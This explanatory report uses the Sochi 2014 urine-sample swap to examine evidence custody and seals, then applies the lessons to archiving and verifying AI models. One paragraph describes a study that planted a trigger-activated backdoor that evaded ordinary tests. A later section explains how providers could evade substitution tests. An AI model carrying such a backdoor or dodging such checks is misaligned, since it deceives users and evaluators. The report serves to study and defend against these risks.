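Another IAEA seal, called COBRA, makes reuse harder. Its wire is a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. According to the IAEA, inspectors shine a light through the bundle and photograph the pattern when they install the seal, then compare it with a new photograph at each inspection. Because closing the seal creates the pattern, anyone who opened and reclosed it should produce a different one. The BEREG-KIT's number was the same before and after the swap, and closing the bottle created no such pattern that a tamperer would have to reproduce.

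IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology Demonstrated* describes the replacement for the copper and brass seal. The agency planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023. The new seal has patterns etched into its surfaces, and inspectors can verify it on the spot with a hand-held reader. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, where, and when.

The IAEA often fits COBRA and metal seals together, so that an intruder has to defeat both. It also backs up its seals with surveillance equipment, and at one point had more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors at nuclear sites, alongside some 23,000 seals. A camera on the B storage room at Sochi would have shown Kudryavtsev leaving with bottles at night, if the recording had gone to somebody outside the laboratory.

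Nuclear seals can still be defeated. The 46 safeguards seals that Johnston's team defeated included types already relied on around the world, and he says none required a sophisticated attack. He does not name those types in his published summaries, and his work predates the new IAEA seal, so it is unclear how the agency's present system would fare. Its clearest advantage over the Sochi system is that the agency's own inspectors routinely examine the seals, even when they don't suspect tampering.

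### Why did nobody look inside the caps before 2016?

Johnston and Garcia grade attacks on seals by how close an inspection they survive. The least successful attacks fool only the usual check. Better ones survive an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal, or even at the inside once it is opened. The best survive a full forensic examination. The researchers put about 15 per cent of 289 successful attacks in this top grade because they knew of no technique that would reveal them. A close enough inspection could have revealed the rest.

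No check made in 2014 detected the Sochi swap. The caps were intact and locked, and their numbers matched. At least 36 of the bottles failed a forensic examination three years later, and they would have failed one the day after the swap.

There were several chances to carry one out. If Rodchenkov's account of the second rehearsal is right, tampered bottles reached Switzerland months before the Games. The Sochi bottles were stored there from 2014, and WADA had the seized Moscow samples from that December.

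Nobody had a reason to check the bottle caps for damage, because the A samples had tested negative and a laboratory retesting the B urine would have been looking for drugs. Investigators did not examine the caps until Rodchenkov's public allegations in May 2016 prompted them to.

### What would routine inspection need?

Nobody recorded what the caps looked like when athletes sealed their bottles in February 2014. If someone had photographed each cap then, Champod's team could have checked whether each scratch was made after sealing, instead of inferring its cause from its shape and position.

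The officer could have noted on the doping control form how far the cap had turned. This even simpler record would have helped with the argument over loose caps by allowing a direct test of Champod's estimates. The swappers would also have had to reproduce that detail, although they had copies of the forms and could have matched it if they had thought to.

Johnston recommends training seal inspectors with many examples of attacked seals, and says that they rarely have even a genuine seal for comparison. His team showed how much such a comparison can matter by forging impressions of ancient clay seals. Volunteers who tried to pick out the forgeries were wrong nearly a third of the time. Yet the forgeries were 7.5 to 9.5 per cent smaller than the originals, which is a reliable sign of forgery when the two are side by side but easy to miss otherwise.

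The main obstacle for sport is time. At 8 to 12 hours a bottle, examining one bottle from each of 300,000 samples a year would take 2.4 to 3.6 million hours, or the full working time of about 1,300 to 2,000 people. Training is a smaller obstacle, since some of the Lausanne examiners had only 15 days of it.

Random checks would take far less work and could still expose a large scheme. If someone had drawn ten of the 232 questioned bottles at random in 2014 and examined them by the Lausanne method, they would have had about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one of the 36 with multiple T marks. With 20 bottles, the chance would have been 97 per cent, for at most 240 hours of work. The IOC had chosen those 232 for examination, so a draw from all the bottles at the Games would have had to be larger to give the same chance. Random checks are unlikely to find a single swapped sample.

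**A known rate of false alarms.** Stricter inspectors report more untouched seals as tampered with. Johnston and Garcia consider false alarms and missed tampering about equally harmful in most uses of seals. They add that inspectors become unusually suspicious during experiments. The volunteers who inspected the clay seals called far too many of them forgeries, although they knew most were genuine.

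False positives are a bigger problem in routine checks than in the Sochi investigation, because most of the bottles come from athletes whom nobody suspects. Suppose someone has tampered with one bottle in 10,000, and examiners catch every such case but also wrongly flag one untouched bottle in 1,000. Among 10,000 bottles, they will flag the one that was tampered with and about ten that were not, so only about one flagged bottle in 11 is a real case. A mark found in a routine check should therefore lead to tests of the urine for salt and DNA before any charge against the athlete.

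The way to measure the error rates is to slip test bottles into the normal flow of work, some untouched and some opened and resealed by a colleague. The inspectors should not know when they are being tested. Johnston and Garcia found that when managers knew about a test, they often sent their best inspectors, who were on high alert and did not follow their usual procedure.

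## Who should hold the evidence, and how can the holder be checked?

Even a skilled seal inspector has to work with a bottle that someone else has stored. At Sochi, that person was Grigory Rodchenkov, who directed the laboratory and, by his own account, ran the sample swapping. A swapped bottle could still have a flawless custody record, because such records depend on the custodian's honesty.

Besides relying on the record, WADA inspected the laboratory before the Games, sent observers during them and knew the building had cameras.

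### What the outside checks at Sochi missed

Three laboratory employees described the inspections to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Grigory Krotov said that WADA first visited in January 2013 and that other visits followed over the next 12 months. Evgeny Kudryavtsev said that WADA's science director oversaw an examination of every room in January 2014. Yuri Chizhov said that the inspectors looked into "every nook and cranny" and made only minor technical remarks. All three argued that nobody could have run a swapping scheme in such a closely inspected building. But inspectors can only establish what a building is like on the day they visit, and Rodchenkov said that a cover hid the hole in the wall.

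WADA's *Report of the Independent Observers*, written after the Games, was favourable. The observers were satisfied with the chain of custody, although some samples had gone straight to the laboratory instead of through a central depot. They praised the analysts' competence and the security around the building. The laboratory staff had also correctly reported all the control samples that had been mixed in with the athletes' urine samples without their knowledge.

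None of this conflicts with Rodchenkov's story. The analysts were good at their work, but on the morning after a swap the urine they tested was clean. The guards at the only entrance kept strangers out, but they didn't stop Rodchenkov, who was the laboratory's director.

The observers noticed that the stickers bearing the sample codes could come off the doping control forms, so someone might move a code to another athlete's form. The IOC told officers to initial across the edge of each sticker, but not every station did so consistently. The observers also noted that a representative of the Russian sports ministry was in the laboratory. This person belonged to neither the laboratory's staff nor the IOC's medical commission, and the observers could not identify the person's role. With hindsight, this second observation was more important, but their report makes no recommendation about it.

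The report recommended that a competent anti-doping agency in the host country deliver all anti-doping services at a Games, with an independent task force to deal with any conflict of interest. That recommendation now looks unwise. The task force would have overseen the choice of athletes and the testing, but the report gave it no role in guarding stored samples, and less than two years later WADA declared Russia's agency non-compliant.

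Thierry Boghossian, the observer who followed the laboratory's work, told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he had full access and visited at various times, but stayed away on about four days. He recalled spending the nights of 8 and 9 February there. On two other days he left at around nine in the evening, and on most of the rest between five and six. The samples that Rodchenkov says he swapped arrived after one in the morning, so by Boghossian's own recollection he was in the building at that hour on only two nights.

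This fits Rodchenkov's statement that he swapped no samples on the two nights when Boghossian stayed late. But one sample is hard to explain. A women's ice hockey player's urine from 9 February contained 494 mmol/l of sodium, and the IOC's kidney specialist believed that someone had manipulated it. If both men remember correctly, nobody swapped it on the night it arrived. Somebody could have opened the B bottle later, but the laboratory would normally have tested the A urine by then. If nobody did, either one of the men is mistaken about the nights or the sample was genuine.

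More night visits would have interrupted the tampering but might not have exposed it. Rodchenkov says he and Chizhov always checked for outsiders first, so they could have waited for a late observer to leave.

Cameras can keep recording after people leave for the evening. Kudryavtsev and Chizhov testified that there were cameras throughout the laboratory, and Kudryavtsev added that electronic badges controlled access to individual rooms. Chizhov said WADA's observers often watched the footage and that he had watched some with one of them. But Boghossian could not recall checking any footage and did not know of any other observer who had.

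Footage might have settled several disputes. Rodchenkov said Kudryavtsev passed the bottles through the wall from a room where, according to Kudryavtsev, two or three employees were always present. Krotov said his section started analysing the night's samples at about three. If Kudryavtsev and Krotov are right, the swaps would have taken place close to colleagues who were awake and working. But both men denied the scheme, and WADA later recovered messages in which Kudryavtsev arranged for a false time on a custody form, so their word alone is weak evidence.

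McLaren told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that he had never tried to obtain the footage or find out where it was. He had not sought Rodchenkov's mobile phone records either. The Russian authorities did not give him the laboratory's other data, and by 2016 they might have refused to hand over the recordings too, or might no longer have had them. The time to secure them was during the Games. If the team worked between one and five in the morning, one camera on the door of the B storage room would have recorded 68 hours of relevant footage over the 17 nights, and a reviewer could have watched much of it at high speed.

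### Where did the bottles go afterwards?

The Sochi bottles left Russia after the Games and went to the anti-doping laboratory in Lausanne, as was normal practice. Before Sochi, the South China Morning Post's *IOC to re-test samples from Turin Winter Olympics* described a freezer there in which the IOC had kept every sample since the 2004 Athens Games.

The move to Switzerland came too late to prevent the swap, because the bottles already held the replacement urine, but it preserved the evidence. The Moscow laboratory, however, still held other samples. When WADA announced in December 2014 that it would collect them, the laboratory destroyed those from before 10 September, which it no longer had to keep. According to *The Independent Person Report*, Rodchenkov then listed 37 athletes whose remaining samples might cause trouble and met the deputy sports minister, who called in the FSB. Its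 team came that night, and by the next day the bottles were in the laboratory without their caps. Investigators later tested the urine in three of them and found DNA that was not the athlete's.

The Sochi bottles were in Lausanne when Rodchenkov went public in 2016, so the people who had tampered with them could not destroy them or try to hide the tampering better, as they could have in Russia. Some bottles went to London for McLaren's tests, and the University of Lausanne examined the caps in 2017. According to the IOC's *Sochi 2014 re-analysis and investigations*, every available urine sample from the Russian athletes at Sochi has had both a new drug test and a forensic examination.

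Control over the retesting then passed to the International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body that has run the IOC's anti-doping programme since 2018. In December 2020 it announced that it would retest more than half of the Sochi samples, from every country, at the Lausanne laboratory. It expected to finish the analysis by mid-2021 and the resulting cases before the Beijing Games of February 2022 (ITA, 2020). In December 2022 it still listed Sochi as the next programme to complete (ITA, 2022).

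It is uncertain whether the bottles still exist in 2026. The ITA did not say in its 2020 and 2022 announcements what would happen to them after the retesting. The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* states that storage was extended from eight years to ten after the 2016 Rio Games, and the ITA was still planning work on the Sochi samples after eight years. The ten years ended in February 2024. After that, a new positive test could no longer lead to a sanction, which removed the main reason to pay for freezer space. The bottles would still be useful to anyone who wanted to repeat the toolmark study with better controls.

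### Separating the custodian from the result

The most obvious remedy is to keep evidence away from people with a stake in what it shows. The Sochi laboratory was a satellite of the Moscow laboratory, so a Russian state laboratory was testing Russian athletes at a Games that Russia badly wanted to win.

Since 2021, WADA's laboratory standard has required laboratories to be administratively and operationally independent of any organisation that could put undue pressure on them, including sports bodies and ministries of sport. This makes it harder for a deputy minister to give orders to a laboratory's director. It gives less protection against a security service, which can threaten or recruit staff regardless of who pays their salaries. An independent laboratory also remains subject to its country's police. In Moscow, the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory building when someone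 altered the data.

In 2020 the ITA set up a central facility for long-term sample storage, with an IOC fund of up to $5 million. According to the ITA, the facility takes samples from the Games and samples that national agencies and sports federations collect in the months beforehand. The earlier samples may be the more valuable addition, because someone who swaps an athlete's urine at the Games would also have to tamper with bottles from the previous autumn, which another organisation now holds. But the urine has to reach the facility unaltered, and a national laboratory may have analysed it first.

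The benefit of long storage is well established. The IOC began retesting samples from the 2012 London Games before the Rio Games. The ITA took over the work in 2018 and finished it in 2022. Together they retested 2,727 samples, which led to sanctions for 73 violations and the withdrawal of 31 medals. Most of the cases involved steroids that a newer test could detect. The retesting of Rio samples had produced ten positive findings and was almost complete by January, according to ITA (2026).

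The ITA describes itself as free of actual or perceived conflicts of interest, and it certainly has less stake in the results than the Moscow laboratory had. But the IOC, which pays for the storage, has an interest in how its Games look. The ITA also stores the samples, decides which to retest and prosecutes the resulting cases. It could not easily invent a violation, because accredited laboratories do the analysis and the Court of Arbitration for Sport decides the cases from the Games. It could more easily overlook one by not retesting a sample. Outsiders could partly check for this if the ITA published how many samples it retested from each country and sport.

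### Sending the bottles abroad, or to different places

Storing a sample abroad protects it only after it has been shipped. At Sochi, the swappers needed a few hours on the first night after a test, so shipping samples at the end of the Games gave them ample time. If each sample had been shipped on the evening of the test, they would have had to intercept it on the road or at the airport, away from their prepared room and freezers of clean urine.

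One practical objection to sending everything abroad immediately is that the Games need quick results. At Sochi, the IOC's rules required a case to be finished within 24 hours of telling the athlete about the alleged violation, unless the IOC president extended the deadline. WADA noted that some hearings took place before the laboratory had analysed the B sample. This would happen more often if every B bottle had to be shipped to another continent.

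A better compromise is to separate the two bottles at the doping control station. The A bottle goes to the laboratory, and the B bottle goes to a storage facility in the same city run by a different organisation, which releases it if the athlete asks for the second analysis. Anyone who replaced the urine in the A bottle would then leave the original urine in the B bottle. Rodchenkov faced this problem with the 67 samples in 2012.

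Split custody, with the A and B bottles held by different organisations, would have made the Sochi scheme much harder. It requires a second cold store, a second courier run and a second set of records for each session. It would not reveal that a lookalike had urinated in the athlete's place, because both bottles would contain the lookalike's urine. The two organisations must also be independent of each other, since a second store run by the host country's sports ministry would not have protected the samples. Finally, someone has to compare the bottles. If the A sample is clean and nobody tests the B sample, a mismatch will go unnoticed.

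### Two keys

A two-person access rule, which banks use for vaults, prevents anyone from entering the store alone. It protects well against a single thief but poorly against a group, and by Rodchenkov's account at least four people took part in the night work at Sochi. The rule would not have stopped the tampering if Rodchenkov and Kudryavtsev had held the two keys.

The second key therefore has to belong to an outsider. Keeping an outside keyholder on duty around the clock for the 17 days of the Games would have taken 51 eight-hour shifts, a small expense for an Olympic Games. It would be cheaper to lock the B bottles away as soon as they arrive and open the store only at set times, since the laboratory rarely needs a B bottle urgently, and almost never in the middle of the night. Kudryavtsev could then have taken a bottle only before it reached the store. But he received the samples and,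 according to Rodchenkov, was alone with the B bottles on the way to the storage room, so the outsider would have to be at the door when the courier arrived.

### Why the control samples found nothing

Blind control samples are inexpensive, and they catch both careless laboratories and dishonest ones that make up results at random. They could not have caught the swap at Sochi, because the swappers used photographs of particular athletes' forms to find those athletes' samples. A control sample belonged to no protected athlete, so nobody had a reason to touch it.

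A control sample can test the custodian only if the custodian would see a reason to tamper with it. For example, an athlete on the host team could secretly work with the investigators and provide urine containing a harmless marker substance. If the marker were missing from the B bottle a week later, someone would have swapped the urine. This would be powerful evidence from a single bottle, but it requires an athlete willing to take a serious personal risk and investigators who already know enough to choose the right athlete.

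Investigators could get a similar result without an informer if the doping control station separately sealed a third, smaller portion of each athlete's urine and sent it straight to another country. A laboratory could later compare its salt and creatinine with those in the B bottle. Storage might explain small differences, but not sodium of 60 in one and 845 in the other. Athletes, who already have to produce at least 90 millilitres, would need to provide more urine.

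### How many bottles would random inspection need?

A custodian cannot prepare for a random inspection if an outsider selects the bottles and collects them at once. The Moscow laboratory had advance notice of its inspection in December 2014.

If the 36 bottles with multiple T marks were the altered ones among the 232 at Lausanne, and an examiner would recognise all of them, the chance that ten bottles drawn at random include none of the 36 is

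196/232 × 195/231 × … × 187/223 ≈ 0.18

so the chance of finding at least one is about 82 per cent, for 80 to 120 hours of work. If examiners recognised only half of the altered bottles, the chance would fall to 56 per cent.

The 232 were not a representative sample of the whole Games, however. WADA's observers counted 215 samples that were too dilute and said these were 10 per cent of all urine samples, which implies a total of about 2,150. If the same 36 were the only altered bottles among those 2,150, a random draw of ten would have had only a 16 per cent chance of including at least one. Bringing that chance back to 82 per cent would have taken about 100 bottles and 800 to 1,200 hours.

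Drawing more heavily from the host country's medallists would lower the number again. Officials already choose many athletes for drug tests by risk, and only the host team's government controls the building. Athletes might still object that this treats one team as suspects.

A draw of this size can show that someone is altering samples, but it cannot establish that the bottles left in the freezer are untouched. Finding tampering would raise the question of what to do with all the remaining bottles.

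### One dishonest analyst in Massachusetts

American courts had to answer that question in the case of Annie Dookhan, a chemist who worked from 2003 to 2012 at a state laboratory in Boston that tested suspected drugs for the police. She was far more productive than her colleagues because she often identified drugs by looking at them instead of testing them. She also admitted adding known drugs to some samples so that a repeat test would match the result she had reported. In 2011 she removed 90 samples from the evidence store without signing them out, and the log later turned out to contain a colleague's forged initials. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison.

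Many of her results were probably right, since police officers usually have some reason to think that a white powder is cocaine, but nobody could tell which ones. Suppose an analyst reports 20,000 results, of which 400 are invented and wrong. Each defendant can fairly say that his might be among the 400, even though the other 19,600 are correct. Retesting her samples would show which results were right only if the drugs still existed and she had not added anything to them.

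In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that defendants should not have to prove what the chemist Annie Dookhan had done in their particular case. If she had signed the drug certificate as an analyst, the court would presume serious government misconduct. A defendant who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial had he known about it. Deciding so many cases one by one was still too slow, and in 2017 the court dismissed more than 21,000 of them after prosecutors chose to drop them.

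Dookhan worked alone, without a security service to help her. She was able to do damage because she could alter the sample, the result and the record of who had held the sample, so none of the three could be used to check the others. Rodchenkov's laboratory was in the same position with the A and B bottles.

Dookhan's false results harmed defendants, and dismissing the cases also freed some people who had certainly possessed drugs. At Sochi the false results helped athletes, so throwing them out would have punished nobody. The IOC needed positive proof of a violation, but the custodian had destroyed the best evidence.

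### Who has to prove what when custody fails?

The World Anti-Doping Code, on which the IOC's own rules are based, deals mainly with the opposite situation, in which a laboratory reports a positive test and the athlete claims that someone mishandled the sample. The Code presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the required procedures for analysis and custody. The athlete can rebut this by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that the laboratory departed from those procedures in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result. The organisation that brought the charge must then prove that the departure did not cause the result.

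A missing signature is rarely enough for an athlete to win a case. Suppose nobody recorded where a bottle was for four hours, and the laboratory then found a steroid in it. The athlete would have to explain how the steroid could have got into the bottle during that time. If he did, the accuser could answer that the seal was intact, or that the urine also contained the drug's metabolites.

Presuming that an accredited laboratory handled a sample properly is reasonable as long as most laboratories are honest and most gaps in their records are clerical. Without that presumption, a late courier could invalidate a sound positive test. But the Sochi laboratory was accredited throughout the Games. An innocent athlete whose sample had been spiked there would have had to rebut the presumption with evidence held by the people who spiked it.

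The presumption was of little help to the IOC either. A negative result does not prove a violation, so the IOC had to build a case against each athlete from the beginning, while arguing that its own appointed laboratory had corrupted the evidence. The Court of Arbitration for Sport left the burden of proof on the IOC. In the dispute over the Moscow data, it again refused to make athletes prove that the tampering had nothing to do with them, and sanctioned the Russian agency instead. That is the fairer choice, because athletes cannot protect their stored samples. However, a state that destroys evidence thoroughly enough may save many of its athletes from individual charges.

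The ITA's decision to retest samples from every country at Sochi could have exposed the other problem. If it had found a steroid in a Norwegian's or Canadian's B bottle, the athlete's lawyer could have pointed out that people with access to the store knew how to open the bottles, and that Rodchenkov says a deputy minister once asked him to put a drug into a Ukrainian rival's sample. The lawyer would still have needed evidence of tampering with this particular bottle, most convincingly marks inside the cap. An unmarked cap and a full set of metabolites would have made the defence difficult, though some drugs pass through the body largely unchanged and leave no such set.

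## How could a stored AI model be altered or swapped, and what would reveal it?

Sports bodies store urine samples because a later test may detect a drug that earlier tests missed. An AI developer could keep a copy of a released model for the same reason. Developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. If they don't find a capability, the model may lack it, or the testers may not have known how to bring it out. A better method could later show which is true, but only if someone has kept the model.

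Some behaviour also appears only with particular inputs. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in an AI system that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. On ordinary test questions the system made the same decisions as an untouched version, but with the trigger it often gave harmful answers. The experiment shows that a test can miss such behaviour, but because the researchers planted the instruction themselves, it doesn't show that released models have it.

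Anyone who retests an archived model faces the same problem as the laboratory in Lausanne. The result is useful only if the model in the archive is the one people used at the time.

### What does the archive have to contain?

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Users never deal with the weights alone, however. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list many other parts that a provider can change without changing the weights, and Su and colleagues give a similar list. For a retest of the same system, the archive needs at least these:

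| Component | What it does | What goes wrong if it is missing or different |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | There is nothing to test |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Cut text into the units the model reads and lay out the conversation | The same question reaches the model in another form |
| Inference code and settings | Run the calculation and control how random and how long the answers are | The answers change |
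| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the user's text | The model may refuse what it used to answer, or the reverse |
| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers | The retest shows dangers that users could not reach, or hides ones they could |
| Tools and reference documents | Let the model search, run programs or look things up | Abilities that depend on them disappear |
| Routing rules | Decide which of several models answers a request | The retest may examine a model that few users met |

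Retesting the weights without the filters shows what someone could do with a stolen copy. To learn what an ordinary customer could have obtained, testers need to run the complete system, which they can't do if the archive holds only the weights.

A product name is not enough to identify a snapshot because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, the weights, filters and servers behind the name can change while it stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Abraham and Bucknall found dated or numbered versions at all nine providers they examined, but only two published a central table showing which version each general name currently referred to.

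The archive therefore needs a dated record of every change. This is manageable because the weights are by far the largest part, and a system prompt may be only a few pages long. A developer can store each set of weights once and keep every version of the smaller parts.

### How to seal a file

A digital seal is tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, and making one takes four steps:

1. The developer runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file with even one bit changed gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.
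2. The developer signs the hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key approved this hash.
3. An outside timestamping service adds the time from its own clock and signs the result. This shows that the hash existed by then.
4. The developer enters the signed hash in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. Outsiders keep copies of the log, so they would notice if its operator rewrote it.

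The last two steps matter most when the custodian is dishonest. A developer who holds the private key can alter a model, compute a new hash and sign it, and the new signature will be as valid as the first. But the developer cannot give the new hash an old date or remove the old entry from the log. The administrator in Moscow could set back the clock on his own server before the database was copied, but not one in another country.

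A snapshot may consist of hundreds of files. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces them to a single number, the root. It hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains.

A toy version is small enough to check with a calculator. Suppose that each of four files is a single 8-bit number. To get its hash, square the number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. To join two hashes, write them side by side as one six-digit number and apply the same rule. The table shows what happens when someone changes the last bit of the weights file:

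| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | 10110010, or 178 | 10110011, or 179 |
| Hash of the weights | 777 | 137 |
| Hash of the tokenizer (45) | 031 | 031 |
| Hash of the system prompt (90) | 124 | 124 |
| Hash of the safety filter (203) | 332 | 332 |
| Weights and tokenizer together | 777031 gives 829 | 137031 gives 949 |
| Prompt and filter together | 124332 gives 107 | 124332 gives 107 |
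| Root | 829107 gives 083 | 949107 gives 372 |

The root changes from 083 to 372, so anyone who recorded the original root can tell that something changed. If they also kept the other hashes, they can trace the change to the weights. The toy rule would be useless as a real seal because it has only 499 possible values, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for SHA-256, and a forger could soon find another file that gives the same result.

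The tree also lets a developer prove that one part belongs to the sealed snapshot without revealing the rest, including the weights. To prove this for the system prompt, the developer hands over the prompt and two hashes, 332 for the filter and 829 for the other pair. The examiner hashes the prompt to get 124, joins it with 332 to get 107, and joins 829 with 107 to get 083. For a million files, the developer would need to supply only 20 hashes.

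### Model signing in practice

Most of the tools already exist. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature file lists the hash of every file in the bundle, such as weights, configuration and tokenizer, and that one signature covers the whole list. The signature file is separate, so signing doesn't require altering or repackaging the model.

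Developers can sign a model with their own keys or through Sigstore, a public system for signing software. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore hashes the content, signs the hash and records the signer's identity and signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of a program that does this for models with a single command.

Some large companies use the format. NVIDIA signs each model version in its public catalogue. IBM tells users of its Granite models how to check that the signature belongs to a particular IBM email address. According to OpenSSF, developers at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, tried a version that signs a model automatically during upload.

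*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that when a server downloads a signed NVIDIA model, verifying the signature is still a manual step. If an operator skips it, the server will load an altered file just as it would a genuine one. The marks in the Sochi caps similarly went unnoticed because nobody checked for them.

Another gap is that people often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, someone, often a third party, quantizes it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The developer's signature does not cover the resulting file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized files. For 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the source weights and calibration data. But none recorded the software build in enough detail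 to recreate the quantized file bit for bit from the records alone.

Liu and Tsai picked four collections of files that disclosed more than most and worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model. They then recreated seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another. A few more lines of records would therefore have made most of these files checkable. An archive should keep the exact file that users ran and the recipe that links it to the signed original.

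A signature also protects only the files it lists. Su and colleagues changed a setting that their list left out, and many of the model's answers changed while all the hashes still matched. A developer could sign the weights and tokenizer correctly, and an examiner might still be unable to tell which safety filter had been in use. Sharif has proposed signing much more, including the training data, each deployment and individual answers. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, not an agreed standard.

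### The counterpart of clean urine

These protections cover only what happens after someone computes the first hash. If the developer deposits a different model from the one it released, the hash, signature, timestamp and log entry will all be genuine. Every later check will succeed, and the retest will clear a model that the public never used.

Substituting a model before it is sealed has the same effect as using the clean urine bank at Sochi. It is easier to hide because the developer doesn't have to break a seal, while the swappers at Sochi had to open sealed bottles. In this respect, the fraud is more like that of the weightlifters who sent lookalikes to give urine for them.

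The best substitute would be a model closely related to the released one. Developers regularly save the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from before the model acquired a dangerous skill would have the same architecture and much the same style as the final version. It would be like an athlete's own urine from a drug-free month, which passes a DNA test.

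Tests of a model's writing style have a similar weakness. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, cite earlier work in which a program identified with about 98 per cent accuracy which of several models had written a text. When they used the same kind of program to tell a model from its quantized copy, it was right about half the time, no better than chance.

A developer would have a motive to alter or swap a stored model if a bad retest could lead to lawsuits or penalties, and the developer is usually also the model's custodian. An engineer could also archive the wrong model by accident, by picking the wrong checkpoint from a long list. The seal on that file would still be valid, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

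The simplest precaution is to compute the hash in front of an outside witness, before anyone knows the results of the release tests. Athletes seal their sample bottles in front of a doping control officer for the same reason. If outside evaluators have the model files, they can hash what they test and publish the hash. But many evaluations run through the developer's own servers, where evaluators see only the answers and must trust the developer about which model produced them.

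A hash published at the time of testing would also not show whether the developer later sold the same model. Abraham and Bucknall compared the safety documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and six other providers with the models those companies offered to customers. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that customers were using the model described in the document.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

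Attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of the software and data it has loaded, can link the archive to the public service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a typical design. When the machine starts, a protected part of the processor hashes the program, weights, prompt template and important settings. It signs the combined hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier then compares the hash with an approved list in a public log.

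*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The hardware signs a record linking the hash of the model, the test and the result, so nobody can run the test on one model and attach the result to another. It can later sign a similar record for a user, linking a question and its answer to the model that passed the test.

An archive can usefully compare the hash in the deposit with the hashes that the hardware signed while customers were using the service. If they match, a developer who deposited a weaker model must also have sold that weaker model. The developer would then lose the commercial benefit of the better model, which would remove most of the reason for the fraud.

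The slowdown appears tolerable, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on a single chip, with and without the protection. With one request at a time, the protected chip produced 99 tokens (words or parts of words) per second instead of 117, a loss of 15 per cent. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works, the loss was under 3 per cent. The largest models run on many chips together, so these figures may not apply to them.

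Attestation has to cover the machines that serve real customers. Otherwise, a provider could run the model it claims to use on one machine for inspectors and a cheaper model everywhere else. A signed record with every answer would reveal the swap if users or their software checked the records.

Attested hardware also moves trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer, which is an improvement if the manufacturer has no stake in the result and its protections work. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested hardware as adequate against a moderately capable opponent who retrains a model and passes it off as the original. It finds no mechanism adequate when the opponent is a state running the system itself. The FSB worked for about two years on defeating the sample bottle's cap, and a security service that physically holds the computers might put at least as much effort into defeating a chip.

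Researchers have also developed ways to prove mathematically, without a trusted chip, that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute no more than a much smaller one would, and the proof will still be valid. The proof confirms that the calculation was correct, but not that the weights were the right ones.

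### Can the answers give a substitution away?

An examiner without access to the hardware can compare the stored model's answers with the original's, but the comparison has to be statistical. A language model picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, so it rarely gives the same long answer twice.

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a test for whether two sets of answers came from the same model. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the test counts how often answers within each set have the same token in the same position, and compares this with how often answers from different sets do. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to measure how large a difference chance alone would produce.

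Cai and colleagues found that the test was easy to evade. If a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a quantized copy, the test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. It performed poorly on smaller models even when the provider sent every request to the copy.

Newer tests are more sensitive. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random choices in advance, so a trusted copy of the model should produce almost the same tokens as the provider's. It could reliably recognise a model quantized to 4 bits from 300 tokens of output, roughly a page of text. But it only works if the provider uses an agreed source of randomness.

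*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model's weights. It works as follows:

1. The examiner calculates how surprising each answer is, given the probabilities that the claimed model assigns to its tokens.
2. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which tends to make all the answers more or less surprising together. The examiner corrects for this by adjusting the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are.
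3. The examiner counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the number with what honest settings produce.

The company tried the test on answers from 26 apparently honest services, and for none did the rate of false alarms exceed 7 per cent. To measure detection, it replaced a tenth of the answers from a model called Qwen3.8-27B with another model's and ran the test on 200 answers at a time:

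| Replacement model | Detected, short answers with fixed settings | Detected, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, from a different family | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

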